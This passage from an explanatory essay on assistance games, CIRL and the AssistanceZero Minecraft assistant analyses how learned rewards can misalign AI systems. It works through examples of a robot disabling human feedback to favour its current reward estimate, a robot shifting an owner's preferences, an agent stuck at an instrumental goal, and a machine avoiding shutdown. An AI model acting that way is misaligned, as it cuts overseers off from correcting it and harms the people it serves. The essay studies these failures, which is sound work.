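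Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. They use this fraction because of a limit on efficient computation. If the human has only *k* possible actions, the assistant can have at most *k* different responses, and finding the *k* responses that together serve the most preferences is known to be hard. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

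The total shortfall from this benchmark over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the players agree beforehand on a code for her action sequences, the total grows roughly as √T, and the average halves when the number of rounds grows fourfold.

The assistant follows a simple algorithm that keeps a separate record, for each human action, of which responses have worked well recently. The human's algorithm computes a plan for both players and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. People don't carry out everyday tasks this way, so the theorem has the same limitation as the 2016 one, which also prescribed the human's half of the plan.

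The guarantee also requires that nothing the players do affects later preferences. If each preference can depend on the earlier rounds, there is a game with three preferences and two human actions in which every human-robot pair loses at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. This is a worst case, with preferences chosen to make the players lose points. But the guarantee also doesn't cover milder cases in which the robot changes its owner's preferences, such as by gradually getting them used to instant coffee.

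Changing preferences remove one cause of fully updated deference, because the assistant needs the human's signal again in every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a single preference to future work, but a robot can finish learning and stop deferring to the human in those interactions.

### Whether a small θ gives intent alignment

In a talk surveying the field, Shah said that the "value" in "value learning" need not be normative. If a robot learned to clean your room and then did so reliably, that would count as value learning, with no need to think about population ethics. He suggested that "specification learning" might be a better name, and he listed CIRL as one kind of value learning. On this view, the cooking game already counts as value learning, even if nobody extends it to a person's whole life.

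A narrow θ has practical advantages too. People can check whether Θ covers the dishes somebody might want, and a mistake only spoils a sandwich. *AssistanceZero* suggests applying the same approach to language models, with θ as a written description of a task or a set of tests a program must pass. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user wouldn't notice.

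But Shah treated intent alignment as a different approach, which builds in the motivation to help and expects the learning to follow. In an assistance game, this motivation comes from the payoff, which is the human's reward whatever the size of Θ, so making Θ smaller does not supply it.

A small Θ limits what the assistant is motivated to help with. Suppose a player decides halfway through that she would rather have a garden than a house. The assistant in the Minecraft game will keep trying to infer which house she wants, because its reward depends only on the plan it was given to infer. A human helper would stop building and ask. A narrow assistance game therefore gives something like intent alignment only while what the person wants stays inside Θ. This is an inference from the rules of the games.

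### What the reward leaves out

A reward for one task gives no weight to anything else the person cares about. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, so an assistant that finished the house while the player watched would score just as well. Many people play Minecraft because they enjoy building, so saving them 65 actions could leave them worse off. Such omissions are more serious in a real kitchen, as in Russell's example of a robot that cooks the family cat.

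One reply is that a machine with few possible actions can't do much damage. An assistant that can only place and break blocks can't harm a cat. This fits Hadfield-Menell's suggestion of starting with a broad θ and letting the robot's limited abilities determine what it needs to learn. The reply works for blocks and perhaps for circuit design, but a designer who started with a narrow θ has to widen it as fast as the robot's abilities grow. In his talk, Shah also mentions penalizing a machine for any large impact, which limits the damage from whatever the reward omits.

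*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops θ altogether. Its assistant tries to increase the influence of the human's actions on what happens, so that she can finish tasks in fewer steps. The method scales to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The designer doesn't have to list the things she might want, and so can't leave any out. But people don't always want more influence from an assistant, and someone who is half asleep may just want the coffee.

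### Keeping the feedback coming

Shah himself pointed out that a narrow learner, which has learned only people's instrumental goals, needs continuing feedback if it acts for a long time, because those goals change. If it maximizes its current estimate of the reward, it may also have an incentive to cut that feedback off.

Suppose a robot has learned that a woman wants coffee. She will want coffee on 50 of the next 100 mornings and tea on the other 50, and each drink she wants is worth 1.

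| What the robot does | Score by its current estimate, "coffee" | Score by what she wants each morning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps listening to her | 50 | 100 |
| Disables the feedback and always makes coffee | 100 | 50 |

A robot that maximizes the middle column will disable the feedback, while one that maximizes the last column will keep listening to it, as it should in an assistance game with changing preferences. The problem therefore comes from treating an estimate as the goal rather than from the small size of θ. AssistanceZero's search avoids this mistake within an episode because it scores each simulated step with the θ the network would predict at that step.

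In a discussion of the problem, one commenter proposed having the machine treat feedback as something that no physical action can affect. The commenter also proposed making people's disapproval of tampering outweigh anything the machine could gain by it, and Shah found this second idea promising. He also agreed that uncertainty about the reward can help, but the argument about fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about a fixed θ helps only while there is something left to learn. The assistant in the 2026 game always has a use for the next signal, but none of its actions would disable that signal, so its designers did not have to deal with an incentive to tamper.

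### Means treated as ends

Narrow value learning, as Christiano defined it, deliberately sets out to learn instrumental goals. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go if a machine takes those goals for final ones. Their model has three states:

| State | True reward | What "move" does |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Leads to the instrumental goal with small probability ε |
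| Instrumental goal | −1 | Leads to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M, a large number | Leads back to the common state |

The machine can also stay where it is in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but it can't remain at the terminal goal. The best policy is always to move. It spends 1/ε steps in the common state on average, then one step at each goal, so its average reward is

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2)

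If M = 100 and ε = 1/98, a round trip takes 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the machine's reward function is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1. By that function, moving on earns 105 per round trip, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. So the machine stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

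Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version of this for their model. Let V be the value of each state, meaning the future reward it leads to, measured relative to the average. Suppose the learned reward mixes the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here β is the degree of confusion between ends and means, not the measure of human reliability used earlier. However small β is, the machine gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough.

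A common method of reward learning can produce this confusion. People say which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, and the method treats their choice as based only on the rewards within each stretch. But people also consider what comes next, such as when they choose a car partly by how well it will age. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single steps, then with unlimited data the method learns V instead of the reward. In their model, the machine then gets stuck whenever M is larger than a fairly modest threshold.

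They give an example from earlier experiments with a learned reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent stayed on the top rung because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for compulsive hand-washing. Asking a patient to wait a minute before washing is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient doesn't need the therapist, so a machine that is rewarded for the step may repeat it forever. Similarly, if people want a machine to switch off but reward it for steps towards doing so, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

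The general theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real systems. The result also depends more on the human model than on how narrow θ is. In the usual model for IRL, people choose actions based on the total future reward they expect, so a robot can explain the full kettle as a step toward coffee. The robot makes the mistake again if the designer's Θ contains "she likes full kettles" but not "she likes coffee", or if the human model is wrong about how far ahead she looks.

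In the Minecraft game, the designers knew the goal, a finished house, and rewarded only changes in the distance from it. Breaking a correct block and putting it back earns −1 + 1 = 0, so the assistant can't collect points by undoing and redoing its work. Designers can set up the reward this way for a house because they can measure how much of it is missing.

### What the trained network has learned

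Shah's main doubt about assistance games was that a program found by deep learning would not necessarily reason as the game prescribes. He also knew of no good way to represent uncertainty over a very large set of reward functions.

AssistanceZero partly addresses the second concern. It represents uncertainty about a huge number of possible houses and uses it to plan. But it can handle each location separately because the reward is a sum over locations, and much of what people care about can't be divided that way. Training also compares the network's predictions of θ with the correct house plan, which the researchers have because they chose the house. Nobody has the correct answers for what a person values.

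It does not remove the first concern. The search does reason roughly as the game prescribes, since it uses an explicit prediction of θ and simulates how the human will respond. But the assistant did equally well with the search switched off, when a single network output, trained to reproduce the search's choices, selected every action. A separate output of the same network predicts θ, and nothing in the method forces the chosen action to depend on that prediction. The network may have learned to reason about the human's plan, or it may have learned many building habits that work with the human models and houses it trained on.

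The tests with unseen houses and real players are evidence that the network doesn't rely on the crudest strategies, such as memorizing particular houses. They don't show what it would do when somebody wants something other than a house. The same uncertainty would apply on a larger scale to a language model trained as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, and their outline does not include a separate prediction of θ that developers could inspect.
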